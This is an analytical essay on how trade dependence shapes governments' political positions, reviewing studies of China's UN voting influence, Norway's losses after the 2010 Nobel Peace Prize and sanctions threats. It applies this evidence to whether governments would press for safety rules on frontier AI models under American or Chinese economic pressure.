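The political scientists Gustavo Flores-Macías and Sarah Kreps compared African and Latin American countries' trade with China from 1992 to 2006 with their votes on country-specific human rights resolutions at the UN, which China routinely opposes. They report in *No Strings Attached* (The Diplomat, 2013) that governments that traded more with China were more likely to vote as it did. Some governments, including ones with a long record of promoting human rights, such as Costa Rica's, began to abstain on or oppose resolutions they would once have supported.

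Their explanation is asymmetric interdependence. Trade with China was worth 25% of Angola's GDP in 2006, while trade with Angola mattered far less to China. They add that China may not have planned to change anyone's votes, so a government could have moved closer to China without being threatened.

The result contradicts some earlier work. According to The Journalist's Resource, Robert Ross concluded in 2006 that economic cooperation between two countries did not make their UN votes more alike, and Scott Kastner also found no relationship in 2010. Later research found that African states trading more with China moved closer to the United States on most UN votes, except those on human rights. UN votes are also a weak test of silence towards a customer, because most of these resolutions criticised other countries, such as Myanmar or Iran, and changing a vote had almost no political consequences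 for the government at home.

Kastner (2016), in *Buying Influence*, collected data on three positions that mattered directly to China: whether a government supported China on Taiwan, supported it on Tibet, and recognised it as a market economy. Recognition generally requires a government to use Chinese companies' own prices and costs when it investigates them for selling too cheaply, which tends to result in lower duties. Governments that depended more on trade with China were more likely to grant this recognition, but the evidence on Taiwan and Tibet was ambiguous.

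This difference matters for AI because rules on frontier models can resemble either kind of issue. An AI testing law, like market economy status, concerns how a government treats a partner's companies. A demand that China or the United States restrain its own developers is closer to the political issues, on which Kastner found less evidence that trade made governments accommodating.

### Norway after the 2010 Nobel Peace Prize

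In October 2010 the Norwegian Nobel Committee awarded the Nobel Peace Prize to Liu Xiaobo, an imprisoned Chinese dissident. Norway's parliament appoints the committee, but the government does not control its decisions. China still punished Norway by freezing high-level political contacts and free trade talks, and by slowing health checks on Norwegian salmon at the border.

*Too big to fault* (Kolstad 2016), a working paper later published in a journal, estimated the damage by comparing Norway's exports to China with those of a "synthetic Norway". This is a weighted average of other countries, chosen to resemble Norway before the prize. Its later exports to China serve as an estimate of what Norway would have sold without the dispute.

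| Year | Norway's total exports to China compared with synthetic Norway's |
|---|---|
| 2011 | 3% lower |
| 2012 | 22% lower |
| 2013 | 16% lower |
| 2014 | Almost equal |

Some of the comparison countries may have taken over Norway's lost sales, which would make its losses look larger than they were. After allowing for this, Kolstad puts the total loss for 2011 to 2013 at $780 million to $1.3 billion. Even the higher figure is less than 0.1% of Norway's GDP over those years.

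The loss is easy to miss in the raw figures. Norwegian exports to China rose by more than 50% between 2010 and 2014, according to NewsInEnglish.no's *China trade rises despite boycott*, but before the prize they had been growing by almost 20% a year. Kolstad's method accounts for that earlier growth better than a simple comparison with 2010 does.

The estimate still depends heavily on Iceland, which makes up 67% of synthetic Norway for total exports. Iceland was recovering from a banking collapse and negotiating its own free trade agreement with China, so its exports may have changed for reasons that did not apply to Norway. When Kolstad repeated the calculation for countries that China had not punished, three of them showed a larger shortfall than Norway in 2012, and Norway did not stand out in 2011 or 2013.

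Some Norwegian fish also reached China through other countries. *Effects of Insulting a Nation*, a master's thesis from BI Norwegian Business School, estimates these indirect salmon sales at up to $560 million. That is more than three times Kolstad's highest estimate of lost fish exports, $176 million, though the two figures may cover different years.

Kolstad also looked for changes in Norwegian foreign policy. In 2011 Norway's agreement with China on UN human rights votes was 6.5 percentage points higher than synthetic Norway's, which for this purpose was mostly Denmark. Kolstad concludes that Norway apparently traded concessions on human rights for access to the Chinese market.

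This conclusion is too strong for the evidence. The whole difference between Norway's votes and those of Denmark and the Netherlands, the main comparison countries, came from one of 19 resolutions, on racism and the follow-up to a UN conference in Durban. Norway and 137 other countries voted for it, while every EU member abstained. Norway is outside the EU and had attended a 2009 conference on the same subject, which the Netherlands boycotted, so it may have supported the resolution for its own reasons. After 2011 Norway's votes returned to the expected pattern.

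The political evidence from later years is clearer. In 2014 the Norwegian government refused to meet the Dalai Lama, and in December 2016 it signed a joint statement with China to restore relations. Few governments have promised restraint in writing as explicitly as Norway did in that statement. According to Xinhua's *Full Text* (2016), Norway promised not to support actions that undermine China's "core interests" and said it "will do its best to avoid any future damage to the bilateral relations".

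By Kolstad's estimate, Norway's lost exports had largely recovered two years before that promise, so they do not fully explain it. The hope of future sales may have mattered more. Norway's foreign minister, Børge Brende, was still asking for a "full normalisation" of exports when the two countries issued the statement, so some barriers evidently remained (Norway's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Full normalisation of relations with China* (2016)). Norway also regained political contact with China and restarted the free trade talks.

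### Which comes first, trade or friendship?

A link between trade and friendly political relations doesn't show that trade caused the friendliness. Governments sign trade agreements with countries they already like, and companies prefer to invest where they don't expect a dispute. This reverse causation could make trade look more politically powerful than it is.

Leaders whose countries were selling more and more to China had a reason to avoid the Dalai Lama. Meetings would then be more common where exports were already weak, and the weakness would look like punishment by China. Fuchs and Klann therefore looked for things that made a meeting more likely but should not have affected exports in any other way. They used the Dalai Lama's travels, since Buddhist and Tibetan communities usually invited him rather than governments, as well as the length of his visits and the number of Tibet support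 groups in each country.

This method gave a somewhat larger estimate of the fall in exports, so reverse causation probably does not explain the fall. The test's weakest part is its use of support groups, since an active Tibet movement could deter Chinese buyers even if no leader met the Dalai Lama.

The other studies deal with reverse causation in different ways.

| Study | How it addresses reverse causation | What could still mislead |
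|---|---|---|
| Davis and colleagues | Compares state-owned and private importers buying from the same country, using the previous year's tension | State-owned companies may use a dispute to seek protection from foreign rivals |
| Flores-Macías and Kreps | Looks at how votes changed as trade with China grew | A new government may want both more trade and closer relations |
| Kastner | Compares political and economic issues, which general friendship should affect alike | Governments eager for trade may grant economic favours first |
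| Kolstad | Uses a prize whose timing had nothing to do with Norway's exports | Only one country received this treatment |

Kleinman, Liu and Redding address the problem most directly in *International Friends and Enemies*. They use two changes that no single government could have arranged to suit its foreign policy: China's rapid entry into the world economy and the falling cost of air travel. Both changes increased economic dependence more between some pairs of countries than others. Countries that became more dependent on a partner also moved closer to it politically.

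This is fairly good evidence that economic ties can change politics, and not only on human rights. But cheaper flights also bring tourists, students and officials, who could improve relations without any increase in trade. A country can also move closer to a partner because its people benefit from the relationship, rather than because its government fears retaliation. Either motive could keep a government silent about AI safety, but only a government that was silent out of fear would speak up once the threat of retaliation disappeared.

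### Threats that succeed before anyone carries them out

Studies of sanctions that were actually imposed miss the governments that give way when threatened. Drezner (2003) argues in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* that this omission makes economic pressure look less effective than it is. Suppose a rule is worth 3 to a government and the threatened sanctions would cost it 5. The government drops the rule, and the other side never imposes the sanctions. A government that values the same rule at 8 keeps it and suffers the sanctions, so the only sanctions on record are ones that failed.

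Drezner tested this on sanctions disputes over economic or regulatory issues, which are more like a dispute over AI rules than one over a war. Many ended at the threat stage, and those produced significantly larger concessions than disputes in which sanctions were imposed. Canada fits this pattern because it dropped its digital services tax before Trump announced the new tariff.

Countries choose when to make threats, and they may do so mainly when they expect the other side to give way. If so, a high success rate is weak evidence of how well a threat would work elsewhere. The data also can't include cases where a government held back because it expected a threat.

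Threats of sanctions seem to work far better when the threatened costs are severe. *Using the Carrot as the Stick* cites research by Bapat and colleagues, who found this pattern in a large dataset of sanctions. The threat also has to be credible, and the Supreme Court's ruling made Trump's threat of 100% tariffs over digital taxes less credible.

Drezner's earlier book, *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999), argues that allies may give way more easily than rivals. Countries often impose sanctions on adversaries but rarely win concessions from them. They are reluctant to sanction allies, even though allies can make significant concessions when sanctioned. Rivals expect more disputes and worry that giving way now will weaken their position in the next one, while allies expect fewer and can weigh the demand on its own.

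In the earlier example, a government gave up a rule worth 3 to avoid losing 5 to sanctions. Now suppose it expects that giving way will encourage another demand, which would lose it 4 more. It would then lose 7 by giving way and 5 by resisting, so it does better to resist.

By this reasoning, an American threat over AI rules should worry Canada or Britain more than a similar Chinese threat would worry the United States. But America's advantage depends on its allies expecting few further disputes. If Trump's repeated threats have led them to expect many more demands, they should become harder to coerce, as rivals are.

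### From human rights and China to AI safety and the United States

The human rights results probably overstate how much trade would restrain a government that was seriously worried about AI. Norway's criticism of China's treatment of Liu did not make Norwegians safer. A government that wants frontier models tested is trying to protect its own people as well as others, so it has more reason to accept lost sales. A UN vote is also much easier to change than a law that a regulator has begun to enforce.

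AI rules can also be more provocative because they cost a partner's companies money, whereas no Chinese company lost revenue when Sarkozy met the Dalai Lama. American developers can calculate their losses from a fine or a delayed release and ask their government to retaliate.

China may also react differently to criticism over AI than over Tibet, which it treats as a question of national unity. Its mild response to the DeepSeek restrictions suggests this. Governments can also reduce the risk of punishment by acting together. Fuchs and Klann suggested that leaders coordinate their meetings with the Dalai Lama, or meet him together, to make it harder for China to play them off against one another. Støre, who was Norway's foreign minister during the Nobel dispute, took a similar approach with the AI call in 2026.

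There is some evidence that American trade also influences other governments. Wu, Pan and Fu (2015) cite considerable research finding that American aid and trade bring UN votes closer to the US position. *The Geoeconomics of Imports*, which examines American imports and votes in the UN Security Council, argues that sales to the United States bring jobs and dollars that help foreign leaders at home, while the possibility of losing those sales later is an implicit threat. Both effects could discourage a government from confronting the United States over AI safety, even if no American official mentioned tariffs.

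The Chinese effects are a poor guide to how large American ones would be. Fuchs and Klann found that exports fell by at most 17% for about two years, usually without an announced tariff. Trump has openly threatened tariffs of 25% to 100%, and exporters to the United States would probably lose much more if he imposed the highest rates. But American tariffs require a legal basis and importers can challenge them in court, whereas a Chinese official can delay a shipment of salmon without giving a reason.

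Recent research also examines dependence on imports. *International Power* (2025) measures one country's power over another by the imbalance in their dependence on each other's goods, using pairs of countries from 2001 to 2021. One of its examples is from 2010, when China halted exports of critical minerals to Japan, which bought about 87% of its supply from China. Britain's fear of losing American AI models is closer to this case than to the loss of salmon sales. But the data end a year before ChatGPT appeared, and trade in goods would not capture reliance on a model used over the internet.
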